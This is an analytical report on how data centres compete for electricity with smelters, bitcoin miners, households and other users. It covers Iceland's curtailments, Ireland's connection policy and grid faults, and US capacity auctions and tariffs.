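Iceland's electricity generation quadrupled between 1995 and 2015 but has since grown by little more than 1% a year, according to Blöchliger's *Powering the electricity sector in the face of climate change*, a chapter of an OECD survey. A new power project can need around 20 permits from about a dozen agencies. With little spare capacity, the country ran short of electricity when dry weather left its reservoirs low.

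In December 2021 Landsvirkjun reduced the electricity it supplied to fishmeal factories, data centres and smelters whose contracts allowed it, and refused new customers who wanted to mine cryptocurrency (Hafstað, 2021, *Landsvirkjun Reduces Power Delivery to Large Users*). The fishmeal factories soon had no electricity at all and burned oil instead. Alcoa's smelter cut its output by only 1%, but the company expected to lose 1.6 billion krónur in sales at that winter's high prices (McGhee, 2022, *1.6 billion in lost earnings over electricity shortage*).

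The order is clearest for the winter of 2023–24, which Landsvirkjun's *Curtailment continues due to abysmal water year* sets out:

| When | Users affected |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Fishmeal and fish-drying plants; data centres mining cryptocurrency |
| January 2024 | In the south-west: the Norðurál and Rio Tinto smelters, a silicon plant and district heating plants |
| February 2024 | In the north and east: Alcoa's smelter, a silicon plant, an aluminium foil plant and the atNorth data centre |

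The cuts to large users were small. Contracts generally allowed a reduction of about 10% a month, and Landsvirkjun's *Curtailment Impacts Large Power Users in the South* estimates the January cuts at up to 200 GWh, about 1% of what the country generates in a year. In spring the company restored supplies to the smelters several weeks early but kept the restrictions on fishmeal plants and cryptocurrency miners, because it had no surplus power to sell them. Households kept their supply throughout. Landsvirkjun's *Curtailment for Large Energy Users in the South* (2024), which announced more cuts for that October, says the company had never cut priority power in almost 60 years.

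Contracts set this order, not a ranking of the users' value to society. Cheaper contracts gave Landsvirkjun more freedom to cut supply, which suited customers who could cope with interruptions. A fishmeal plant can switch to oil, and a cryptocurrency miner can turn its machines off and on again within minutes. A smelter can trim its output, but if it loses all power for more than a few hours, the metal in its cells begins to solidify. After its transformer failure, Norðurál could not begin restarting the stopped cells until April 2026 and did not expect to reach full production until July.

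The shortage was partly due to a lack of power lines. In September 2024 the reservoir at Kárahnjúkar was overflowing while those in the south were too low, and the grid could not carry enough electricity between them. Iceland's grid operator and its industry federation estimate that electricity cuts have cost about 0.5% of national output a year, mostly in lost exports. The reservoirs had recovered by early 2025, and that November Landsvirkjun saw no sign that it would need to cut supply over the winter.

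### Bitcoin and food

In March 2024 Prime Minister Katrín Jakobsdóttir told the Financial Times that data centres used a significant share of Iceland's green energy and that she wanted the country to grow more of its own food. Her energy plans did not include Bitcoin mining. Data Center Dynamics' *Iceland's PM wants to prioritize food over Bitcoin data centers* notes that the country's president had recently promoted Iceland as a home for AI data centres.

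Bitcoin mining in Iceland used about 120 megawatts, according to an estimate by the mining company Luxor reported by crypto.news. At that rate, it would use a little over 1 TWh a year, or 5% of the country's electricity. That is about as much as all Iceland's homes used, but less than a tenth of what the smelters used.

Jakobsdóttir left office within weeks, and a new prime minister took over on 9 April, but mining still declined. Power companies did not renew their contracts with miners in 2024, Blöchliger reports, and by September Landsvirkjun had halved its sales to data centres to phase mining out. The company had been turning away new miners since 2021, so the change was probably under way before her remarks.

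There is little sign that farmers got the electricity. Landsvirkjun's stated priorities were replacing oil, supporting digital industries and helping its existing large customers to develop. Blöchliger finds that power companies were turning to AI and fish farming, so some of the electricity may produce food, though much of the fish will be exported. Greenhouse growers faced higher bills. A regulator's report published by the Government of Iceland in June 2025 found that the cost of electricity after subsidies, as a share of the selling price, had risen from 24% to 31% for peppers and from 34% to 36% for tomatoes, but had fallen from 26% to 23% for cucumbers.

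AIER, an American free-market institute, also objected to the remarks on economic grounds, mocking the idea of growing corn on a cold island that could earn money from its electricity and buy corn abroad. Jakobsdóttir may have meant grain in general, since the Icelandic word *korn* includes barley. AIER's argument holds as long as trade is reliable, but her concern was food security. A country that imports nearly all its grain might reasonably accept a lower income to reduce the risk of shortages.

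Íslandsbanki finds that AI has so far been replacing cryptocurrency mining in data centres, but cites official forecasts that the centres' electricity use will grow four- to ninefold over the next 25 years. The environmental association Landvernd (2026) has asked parliament to put data centres under special supervision.

### Mozambique and Tajikistan

Mozambique's Mozal smelter used about 45% of the electricity the country produced in 2013 and supplied about 30% of its official exports. It closed on 15 March 2026 after its owners failed to get a new power contract. The smelter had needed about 940 megawatts around the clock, according to Mining Weekly's *South32 Mozambique smelter pause threatens jobs, Eskom earnings*, and drought had reduced the output of Mozambique's dams.

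South32, the Australian company that owns most of Mozal, had negotiated for six years with the government, the Cahora Bassa hydropower company and the South African utility Eskom. In August 2025, seven months before the contract expired, it stopped relining the smelter's cells (South32, 2025). By February 2026 it no longer had the raw materials to keep the plant running, even if someone had offered cheap power. Its chief executive, Graham Kerr, told Business Day that restarting a smelter takes a huge amount of money (*South32 puts Mozal Aluminium on care and maintenance amid power woes*, 2026).

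Mozambique, unlike Iceland, has power lines to South Africa, so its dams have other customers. A smelter there has to pay roughly what those customers would, but aluminium sells for little relative to the electricity used to make it, which limits what the smelter can offer. A data centre would face the same competition, although computing usually earns far more per unit of electricity.

Tajikistan's state aluminium company, TALCO, took about 40% of the country's electricity in the mid-2000s, when many villages had power for only a few hours a day in winter. Unlike Icelanders, Tajik households went short of electricity while a smelter ran, though poor maintenance and low river flow in winter also contributed to the shortages. TALCO's output has since fallen from 416,000 tonnes in 2006 to 82,000 in 2024. At 15 MWh a tonne, the 2024 output would take about 1.2 TWh, or 5–6% of the roughly 22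 TWh that Tajikistan now generates.

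## Ireland, where data centres use 23% of the electricity

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015, 22% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. All the country's homes together used 28% in 2025. The American weapons programme peaked at less than half the data centres' share. Ireland, a rich democracy at peace, reached that share in ten years without rationing, and its homes, farms and factories did not have to use less electricity to make room. A shortage of grid capacity around Dublin, followed by years of political argument over the terms for new connections, slowed the rise.

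Ireland's Central Statistics Office, the CSO, publishes the official series. The amounts are in gigawatt-hours (GWh, a million kilowatt-hours).

| Year | Data centres' share | Total | Data centres | All other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5% | 24,600 | 1,240 | 23,360 |
| 2018 | 8% | 26,730 | 2,182 | 24,548 |
| 2021 | 14% | 28,506 | 4,012 | 24,493 |
| 2023 | 21% | 30,581 | 6,339 | 24,242 |
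| 2024 | 22% | 31,903 | 6,973 | 24,930 |
| 2025 | 23% | 32,986 | 7,663 | 25,324 |

The network company doesn't record which customers are data centres, so the statisticians have to find them among about 2.6 million meters. According to the background notes to CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025*, they search for known operators by name, check particular business parks and examine every meter that records more than 1 GWh a year. Since there is no agreed definition of a data centre, they look for sites that use a lot of electricity but have few employees and no other obvious activity, such as making cement. A few very large sites account for most of the total, so missing a small one barely changes it. The count probably leaves out server rooms in ordinary offices, and it excludes electricity that data centres generate themselves.

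Some published figures are higher. elDiarioAR's *Irlanda toma medidas ante el “significativo riesgo” de apagones* quotes Spain's competition regulator as putting the share at 28% in 2026, and the Spanish prime minister as warning that it could reach 32%. To reach even 28%, data centres' annual electricity use would have to grow by over 2,000 GWh in one year, three times the increase in 2025. These figures probably come from old forecasts, since the IEA predicted in January 2024 that the share would be 32% in 2026.

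### Why data centres came to Dublin

Irish governments encouraged data centres to attract and keep multinational companies, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centre power surge equivalent to adding 160,000 homes to grid*. Low corporate tax had already brought many American technology companies to Ireland, and the cool climate reduces the cost of cooling. Telecommunications lines built in the 1990s also helped, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026). Cloud companies like to put several data centres within a few kilometres of each other to copy data between them quickly, which gave them a reason to build new ones near existing ones. The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reports that almost 100 of the country's nearly 130 data centres are in Dublin.

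Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google own many of Ireland's largest data centres, which serve customers far beyond the country. Irish data centres use about 1,400 kilowatt-hours a year for each resident, more than 20 times the world average. If data centres used that much per person in every country, they would need about 40% of the world's electricity. The share of Ireland's electricity that goes to data centres depends on trade, as does the share of Iceland's that goes to aluminium.

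### Who used the extra electricity

Total consumption rose by 34% between 2015 and 2025, and data centres took about three-quarters of the increase:

$$\frac{7{,}663 - 1{,}240}{32{,}986 - 24{,}600} = \frac{6{,}423}{8{,}386} = 77\%$$

Electricity use outside data centres rose by 1,964 GWh, or 8%. Ireland's population grew by about 16% over the same decade, so this use fell by roughly 7% per person. Between 2018 and 2023, total use outside data centres also fell slightly, while data centres' use nearly tripled.

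Homes used 8% more electricity in 2025 than in 2016, according to the CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption 2025* (2026), but the number of household meters rose by 11%, so the average home used a little less. More efficient lights and appliances and the jump in prices after Russia invaded Ukraine probably explain much of the drop per home. Rooftop solar panels also lower the metered figure, because the meter doesn't record electricity that a household generates and uses itself.

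Large factories used more electricity in 2025 than in 2016. The category that contains most of the big data centres also includes plants that make medicines, chips and cement. Subtracting all data centres from it leaves about 2,600 GWh in 2016 and 3,150 GWh in 2025, a rise of about a fifth. The estimate is approximate because some smaller data centres are in other categories, but there is no sign in it that data centres displaced industry's use of electricity.

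### A share of all energy

Data centres use 23% of Ireland's electricity, but electricity is less than a quarter of the energy that Irish people and businesses use. *Energy in Ireland* (2025), from the national energy authority, SEAI, reports that heat demand was 50.6 TWh in 2024, or 35.1% of final energy use. Total final energy use was therefore about 144 TWh, and the 7.66 TWh that data centres used in 2025 is 5.3% of that.

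Ireland's primary energy use was 163.1 TWh in 2025, according to SEAI's *First Look* (2026). Data centres' metered electricity was 4.7% of that, or about 7% including the fuel burned to generate it, which is ten times the world figure of 0.7%. Ireland's primary-energy factor, the primary energy used per unit of electricity delivered, is only about 1.5, assuming that fossil-fuel stations convert half of their fuel to electricity and the wires lose 7%. The factor is low because 41% of the electricity supply is renewable and another 16% is imported, according to SEAI's *National Energy Balance* (2026). Irish statistics leave out any fuel burned abroad to generate those imports.

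### The halt of 2021

In 2021 two large gas-fired power stations were out of action for months, and the grid operator, EirGrid, issued several warnings that supply was tight. That November the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told EirGrid and the local network company to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. They had to consider whether the grid in the area was already constrained, and whether the data centre could generate its own power or cut its demand on request. The regulator considered a moratorium inappropriate, but according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one. EirGrid said in early 2022 that it didn't expect to connect any more data centres around Dublin before 2028.

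Consumption still almost doubled after 2021, because companies that already had connection contracts kept filling their buildings with servers. Growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 20% in 2023 and 10% in each of the next two years. Data centres' electricity use is now growing more slowly in Ireland than worldwide, where it rose 17% in 2025.

Data centres may be able to use much more electricity under their existing contracts. The Journal's *Ireland's data centres aren't running at full capacity*, a December 2026 investigation, compared actual use with the amounts operators had declared when they applied for environmental licences. On average, the data centres used 60% of what they had planned. Google and Meta used about 95%, Microsoft 81% and Amazon 51%. If the average held for every data centre in the country, full use would take about 12,800 GWh, or a third of Ireland's electricity, without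 any new connections. Microsoft told The Journal that the licence figures describe a site that is fully built and running at its maximum, which few may ever do.

### The terms for new connections

The regulator proposed a new policy in February 2025 and adopted it on 12 December. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes in *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) that it replaces the 2021 direction and covers all new applications from data centres. The CRU sets out the main conditions:

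- A new data centre has to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the maximum power it asks to draw from the grid. The equipment must take part in the wholesale electricity market.
- It has to meet at least 80% of its annual demand from additional renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland, and has six years to get them running. Projects that have received state support don't count.
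- Grid companies have to judge each site by its own location instead of treating a whole region as closed.

According to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026), the generation condition applies in full only to data centres that request more than 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 megawatts. Data centres that meet it face no separate rule requiring them to cut demand when power is short, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). In effect, a data centre can provide flexibility by running a generator while its servers stay on.

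The renewable condition is hard to meet. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre draws 80 megawatts on average, or 700 GWh a year. It would need 560 GWh of that to come from new renewables. At the rate Irish wind farms produced in 2025, that would take about 240 megawatts of turbines, nearly a third of the wind and solar capacity Ireland added that year.

Three environmental groups have challenged the policy in the High Court, arguing that the regulator failed to consider whether the policy would break the state's carbon limits. According to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026), the regulator replied in November 2026 that its main job is to keep the supply secure and that it has no power to set emissions requirements for data centres. The judge has not yet ruled.

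### A fault in June 2026, and a shortage of gas

Data centres can also endanger a grid by suddenly disconnecting from it. On 6 June 2026 a problem at a Dublin substation briefly disturbed the voltage, and about 480 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared at once, 52% of all data-centre demand at that moment. Data centres have backup power, and many disconnect almost instantly to protect their equipment. Power stations are then producing more electricity than is being used, which can destabilise the whole system.

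EirGrid calculated that a worse fault could disconnect up to 90% of data-centre demand, elDiarioAR reports. EirGrid considers about 900 megawatts of data-centre demand compatible with its safety limit, and that demand reached about 1,000 megawatts that June. To reduce the danger, it has been restricting electricity exports, which can raise prices and waste wind power. A new rule, phased in since 27 October, requires data centres on the high-voltage grid to stay connected through brief disturbances. EirGrid can restrict the demand of those that don't comply. The limit on data-centre demand comes from how the equipment behaves, so better equipment should raise it.

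Gas may be harder to supply. Most data centres that generate their own electricity plan to burn it. The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026) reports the regulator's analysis that 17 planned data centres would use as much gas as six large power stations or 2.6 million homes. Ireland has about 2.1 million homes. The regulator warns that there might not be enough gas in extreme cold, and data centres are to get cheaper gas if they accept possible interruptions. Homes would presumably keep their supply, much as they did in Iceland's dry winters.

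### Bills, homes and heating

Households have paid €41 a year more in network charges since early 2026, partly because of data centres, according to The Journal. At an assumed 35 cents per kilowatt-hour, the median household spends about €1,130 a year on electricity, so the increase is under 4%. FactCheckNI's *Energy on this island* quotes estimates from Friends of the Earth, one of the groups in the court case, that data centres may have cost the average household €360 between 2015 and 2023, or €40 a year, and could cost it €295 to €644 between 2025 and 2034. These estimates depend on a guess at what prices would have been without data centres, but even the highest is much smaller than the effect of expensive gas in 2022.

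The grid has continued to connect homes, with about 232,000 more household meters in 2025 than in 2016. The largest increases, 21%, were in County Dublin, Kildare and Meath, near most of the data centres. Meter counts don't measure how many homes builders delayed or never started because they couldn't get a connection, so data centres may have displaced some homes locally.

Data centres' competition with electric heating and vehicles could matter more in future. Fossil fuels still supplied 90% of Ireland's heat in 2024 and, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland still relies on fossil fuel for almost 80% of energy* (2026), 92% of its transport energy in 2025. Homes used 22.3 TWh of heat in 2024. Heat pumps producing three units of heat per unit of electricity would need about 7.4 TWh a year to supply all of it, slightly less than data centres use now. They would need most of that electricity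 in winter, which strains the grid more than a steady load. A review described in The Irish Times' *Data centre expansion must align with energy security and wider social needs* (2025) lists upfront costs, high electricity prices and grid constraints as the barriers to switching. Data centres add to electricity prices and grid constraints, but not to upfront costs.

### Emissions

SEAI estimates that greenhouse gas emissions from Ireland's electricity generation fell from 11.6 million tonnes in 2015 to 6.4 million in 2025. Data centres' electricity use grew sixfold over the same period, but emissions fell because Ireland used more wind power, burned less coal and peat, and imported more electricity. The electricity sector still exceeded its legal limit of 40 million tonnes for 2021–25 by 0.4 million. Data centres used a fifth of the electricity in those years, so slightly slower growth in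 their use would probably have kept the sector within the limit.

The limit for 2026–30 is half that, 20 million tonnes. The Journal calculates that data centres will use up a third of it if their electricity consumption stays at its present level, and more than half if they use all the electricity they planned to. Amazon objects that such figures reflect the national grid and leave out the renewable projects it has paid for.

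New renewables have mostly kept pace with data centres' growing demand. Wind, solar and hydropower together produced about 0.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, while data centres used 0.7 TWh more. The state's climate advisers say this growth in demand is offsetting the gains from renewables (Savage, *Rising data centre demand offsetting green power gains, watchdog warns*). Ireland also lost a tenth of its available renewable electricity in 2025 because of grid constraints (The Irish Times, *Tenth of Irish renewable electricity lost in 2025 due to grid constraints*, 2026). The regulator has approved €18.9 billion of investment in the networks.

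### The argument over building more

The industry complains of five-year waits for a connection and says that Ireland is losing AI investment to Spain and the Nordic countries. It also objects that renewable power delivered over a private line doesn't count towards the 80%. The government is preparing a law on private lines and has a plan to place large users near renewable supplies.

A report by the consultancy KPMG for the Department of Enterprise found that continued growth could help secure 94,000 jobs and €1.6 billion a year in employment taxes by 2030. Few of those jobs would be in data centres, which the CSO identifies partly by their small staffs. The estimate therefore depends on whether technology companies would move their offices if they had to put their servers elsewhere. They might stay, because a Dublin office can use servers in Spain. But a government that relies heavily on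 these companies for tax has reason to be cautious.

Critics question whether Ireland needs more data centres while existing ones have room to grow. Fifteen large projects, with a total of 45 data centres, already have planning permission. Prospective data centres could need another 5.8 gigawatts, almost as much as the country's peak demand, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025). If developers built all of them and they drew 60% of that power on average, they would use about 30 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the electricity Ireland used in 2025.

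EirGrid's forecast is far lower. EirGrid counts only demand that already has a contract, and expects data centres to use 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of the country's electricity. That implies a national total of about 47 TWh, so the forecast includes substantial growth among other users. The forecast may be too high, since EirGrid had projected 9.4 TWh for data centres in 2025 and the CSO measured 7.7 TWh.

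## The United States, where data centres bid against homes and factories

American data centres used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). Converted at the world average of 2.3 units of primary energy per unit of electricity, that was about 1.6% of the country's primary energy, roughly three times data centres' share worldwide that year. The report's central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, well above the 8.8% that the nuclear weapons programme used at its peak.

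American data centres have mostly competed for electricity on price, whereas Ireland's regulator held back new data centres when the grid ran short. Data centres in the United States can pay almost three times as much for electricity as a new aluminium smelter can.

### Forecasts for 2030

Smith and colleagues start from the number of servers that manufacturers have shipped or expect to ship, multiply by the power each one draws, and add cooling. They estimate that data centres will use 9.5% to 15.3% of the country's electricity in 2030. The result depends most on how busy AI servers are when they answer users' requests. Raising their average utilisation from 20% to 30%, and their idle power from 20% to 30% of the maximum, adds a fifth to the total.

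EPRI (2026), a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, bases its estimate of 9% to 17% by 2030 on construction projects. The low figure assumes that most data centres now under construction, and a quarter of those in advanced planning, are running by then. The estimate is 13% if everything under construction is finished, along with three-quarters of the projects in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning. Unlike Berkeley Lab, EPRI includes cryptocurrency mining. The federal Energy Information Administration expected much slower growth in its 2025 outlook, with computing rising from 8% of commercial buildings' electricity in 2024 to 20% in 2050.

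The share also depends on how much electricity everyone else uses. To reach 11.8%, Berkeley Lab assumed that other uses will grow by 24% in six years, although American electricity use barely grew for more than a decade before the AI boom. If other uses grew by 1% a year, the same data centres would take nearly 14%. The study doesn't model whether the grid could supply them. At today's typical utilisation, they would need about 148 GW of grid connections.

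Data centres use a far larger share of electricity in some states than in the country as a whole. In Virginia they use over a quarter, and EPRI expects that to rise to between 39% and 57% by 2030, according to the American Public Power Association. Seven other states, including Arizona, Iowa and Oregon, could pass 20%. In Texas, the Energy Information Administration forecast in 2024 that large flexible users, mostly bitcoin mines and data centres, would use about 10% of the main grid's electricity in 2025.

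### What a kilowatt-hour earns

One of Nvidia's Hopper processors, with its part of the server, draws up to 1.28 kilowatts. Cooling and other building equipment add about 20%, for a total of 1.53 kilowatts. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, which is towards the low end of what cloud companies have charged, it earns

$$\frac{\$2.00}{1.53 \text{ kWh}} = \$1.31 \text{ per kWh}$$

At 14,200 kilowatt-hours per tonne of aluminium and an assumed price of $3,000 a tonne, a smelter earns

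$$\frac{\$3{,}000}{14{,}200 \text{ kWh}} = \$0.21 \text{ per kWh}$$

*Strategic Loads* (Seo 2026), a summary of research by the American energy-security group SAFE, reports that a new smelter needs electricity at about $40 per MWh for decades, while data centres have kept running at about $115. American industry paid an average of $81 in 2024, about twice what a new smelter can afford.

| | Rented AI processor | Aluminium |
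|---|---|---|
| Revenue per kWh | $1.31 | $0.21 |
| Share spent on electricity at $40 per MWh | 3% | 19% |
| Share spent on electricity at $115 per MWh | 9% | 54% |

The smelter also has to buy alumina, which cost about $370 a tonne outside China in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *AA Stock Rises Overnight*. Making a tonne of aluminium takes nearly two tonnes of alumina, or about 5 cents' worth for each kilowatt-hour of electricity the smelter uses. With electricity at $115 per MWh, power and alumina together would take nearly four-fifths of the smelter's revenue before it paid for wages or repairs.

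The processor's $1.31 has to pay for the chips and the building, which cost far more than the electricity. For example, the bitcoin mining company TeraWulf is building a data centre in Hawesville, Kentucky, for the AI company Anthropic, which has signed a 20-year lease worth about $19 billion, or $950 million a year (CNA's *TeraWulf jumps on $19 billion data center lease deal with Anthropic*). TeraWulf (2026) told the state that Anthropic would also spend about $10 billion on servers and related equipment. That is $2 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years.

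TeraWulf expects a 3% local tax on its electricity to raise about $7 million a year, which implies an electricity bill of about $233 million. If the rent doesn't include electricity, that is about 7% of an annual cost of $3.2 billion, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by only about 7%. Including staff and interest payments, which this estimate leaves out, would make electricity's share smaller.

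### Smelters and bitcoin mines that became data centres

The Hawesville site used to be an aluminium smelter. Its owner, Century Aluminum, stopped production in 2022 when energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine, and expected to restart within a year. Prices stayed too high, as Home recounts in *Power trumps tariffs as another US aluminium smelter shuts*. Century sold the site to TeraWulf for $200 million in early 2026, according to 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report.

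The smelter could make 252,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, worth about $756 million at $3,000 a tonne. Anthropic's rent will be $950 million, excluding electricity and chips. American buyers pay more than the world price because of a 50% import tariff, so the smelter's revenue might have exceeded the rent, but it would have had to pay for alumina and power out of that. The closure eliminated over 600 jobs. TeraWulf expects to employ about 95 people there, in addition to Anthropic's staff.

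Data centres gave the owner of Hawesville a better option than waiting for cheap power, but they didn't cause the smelter's closure. Most American smelters had closed long before the AI boom. The country had 25 in 2000, according to S&P Global's *Data center-driven power prices pose major challenge for US primary aluminum sector* (2026), and now has four or five, depending on the source. Molly Beerman, finance chief of the aluminium company Alcoa, said in December 2025 that its existing smelters weren't competing directly with data centres, but that any new smelter would struggle to compete with them.

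Existing smelters with long power contracts can keep operating. Century has been bringing its plant at Mount Holly, South Carolina, back to nearly full output, which Home attributes more to an extended power contract than to tariffs. A proposed smelter in Oklahoma would make 750,000 tonnes a year and need about 1.2 GW around the clock. It still had no power contract in February 2026.

Old smelter sites are valuable because they already have high-capacity transmission lines. Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026) reports that Alcoa has been trying to sell ten of them. One is Massena East in New York State, which closed in 2014 after failing to compete with cheaper foreign producers. Part of the plant has housed bitcoin mining since 2018. NYDIG, a company that grew out of bitcoin mining, now wants to turn the whole site into a data centre drawing up to 635 megawatts,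 of which the existing connection can supply 435.

Bitcoin miners have much the same reason as smelter owners to switch to data centres. At late 2025 prices, an efficient mine earned roughly 8 or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour and had to buy its own machines. If the Hawesville data centre draws its full 482 megawatts all year, its landlord will earn about 22 cents per kilowatt-hour from rent alone, and the tenant buys the chips.

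SAFE argues that the government shouldn't let price decide who gets the power. Hawesville was the last American smelter able to make high-purity aluminium for military use, and a new smelter takes most of a decade to build. The group wants Congress to pay part of the power costs of smelters that the armed forces would need in a war. Military buyers account for about 5% of American demand for new aluminium, so the subsidy would have to keep open plants that mostly serve civilian customers.

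### How data centres raise household bills

Households compete with data centres for electricity mostly through the wholesale market they share. Part of a household's bill pays for capacity, the promise that enough power stations will be available when demand is highest. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., buys most of its capacity by auction.

PJM forecasts peak demand, normally about three years ahead, and adds a reserve. Owners of power stations then offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every accepted station gets the same price, which is usually set by the most expensive offer needed. In the July 2026 auction, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at $325 per megawatt per day:

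$$138{,}318 \times \$325 \times 365 = \$16.4 \text{ billion}$$

The prices below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Each delivery year begins in June.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $165 | $10.9 billion |
| 2024/25 | $29 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $270 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333 | $16.4 billion |
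| 2028/29 | $325 | $16.4 billion |

The price rose elevenfold between 2024/25 and 2028/29, but it started from an unusually low point. Compared with 2018/19, it roughly doubled.

All power stations get the same price, so a few thousand megawatts of extra demand can raise the cost of the whole supply. Forecast peak demand for 2027/28 was about 5,250 megawatts higher than for the year before, and data centres accounted for nearly 5,100 megawatts of the increase, according to PJM (2025). Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost, or 38%, to data centres. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, to them, Utility Dive reports.

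Of the $6.5 billion in costs that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for data centres that companies had yet to build, according to Utility Dive. If developers cancel them, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

A home that adds 2.5 kilowatts to peak demand, a plausible figure for the region, would cost its supplier about $26 a year at the 2024/25 price and about $297 at the latest one. If the monitor's 38% applies, data centres account for about $113 of the $297. The effect on bills varies a lot because some utilities own power stations or have long contracts that shield their customers from the auction. PJM estimated that its July 2025 auction, which raised the price from $270 to $329, would add 1.5% to 5% to some bills, according to Energy Central.

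Limited supply has also contributed to the increase in auction costs. From 2025/26, PJM gave many power stations less credit for reliability, which reduced the capacity they could sell, and owners have retired about 15 GW of generation since 2022. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors hesitate to build new stations because they can't tell how much data-centre demand will appear or how PJM will change its rules. The monitor's figure measures what the auctions would have cost without data centres, but other changes might also have prevented the increase.

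Higher prices have not yet brought much new supply. The July 2026 auction secured only 525 megawatts from new and enlarged power stations and fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target. A temporary cap, which PJM agreed with the region's governors and federal regulators, kept the price from going higher. PJM's simulation suggests that removing the cap would have added $13.3 billion to the cost and secured only 77 more megawatts, assuming owners made the same offers. A high price can encourage construction over several years, but this auction took place less than two years before the capacity was due.

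The region's reserve is 14.7% instead of the intended 20%, so everyone there faces a somewhat greater risk of blackouts. Nobody has had to use less electricity because of the shortfall.

### When a new user lowers bills

New users can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of them. A data centre that buys another 2 TWh without needing new lines or power stations would cut this to 8.3 cents. If serving it added $300 million a year in fixed costs, the figure would rise to 10.8 cents for all customers, unless the data centre paid the difference.

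Recent history mostly fits the favourable case, in which growing demand lowers electricity prices. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Berkeley Lab found in 2025 that average prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where electricity use had grown fastest since 2019. But growth is cheapest where the grid has spare capacity, and the grid operator PJM no longer has enough for the demand it already forecasts.

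Hawesville does have spare transmission capacity, because the smelter's closure left its lines nearly unused. The closure has also cost the local utility, Big Rivers, about $40 million in lost fees. TeraWulf will pay more than $10 million a year for transmission and another $16 million in surcharges, part of which will go to other customers as bill credits. It will also pay for any upgrades. TeraWulf reports that Kentucky's regulator approved the contract in August 2026 and found that it protected existing customers.

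These figures come from the developer and the utility, both of which wanted approval. The contract protects only local customers. Big Rivers will buy the data centre's electricity on the regional market that serves much of the Midwest, where another 482 megawatts of demand could raise prices for people who get none of the credits.

### Rules that override price

When a grid operator runs short of power in an emergency, it normally cuts off whole districts in turn, regardless of what customers there were willing to pay. Several states and grid operators are therefore writing rules to cut power to data centres first.

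Texas has gone furthest, with a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, that applies to users of 75 megawatts or more that connect after 2025. They must install equipment that lets the grid operator have them cut off during an emergency. The operator can also tell large users to switch to their backup generators. The Hawesville contract similarly lets Big Rivers cut the data centre's supply before that of its rural customers.

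PJM has proposed a compulsory register of large users whose supply it could cut when the grid is under stress, with payment for the reductions, according to National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026). From June 2027, new data centres that didn't bring enough generating capacity would get less reliable service. Monitoring Analytics (2026) has proposed a stricter version that would exclude new data centres from the ordinary capacity auction. They would have to bring new generation, buy capacity in a separate auction or accept supply cuts.

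The argument over who pays has delayed new supply. PJM planned a special purchase in September 2026 to make up its 6.8 GW shortfall, with contracts of up to 15 years. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power markets, suspended the plan until February 2027, mainly because PJM hadn't justified how it would divide the cost (National Law Review, *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*, 2026). The Energy Department then urged PJM not to shift the cost to existing customers (Howland, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*, 2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies had promised at the White House in March to protect consumers from such costs. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, says they can't keep that promise under PJM's present rules.

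FERC is also changing how data centres connect to the grid. In December 2025 it told PJM to offer cheaper, limited connections to users beside a power station. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt data centre with 900 megawatts of generation next door, which could reserve just 100 megawatts from the grid. PJM would then plan lines and capacity for only those 100 megawatts. In June 2026 FERC ordered the grid operators it regulates either to show that their rules for large users were adequate or to propose new ones.

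PJM replied on 16 November with a plan to study large users and new power stations together within 12 months, about twice as fast as now. It expects to open the first application window in late November 2027 (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, 2026), so the change will add little to supply before the end of the decade.

Special tariffs address the risk that a planned data centre is never built. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required new data centres above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests to the company then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 gigawatts, which suggests that many had been speculative. Virginia's regulator has approved a similar tariff for Dominion Energy's largest customers, starting in 2027.

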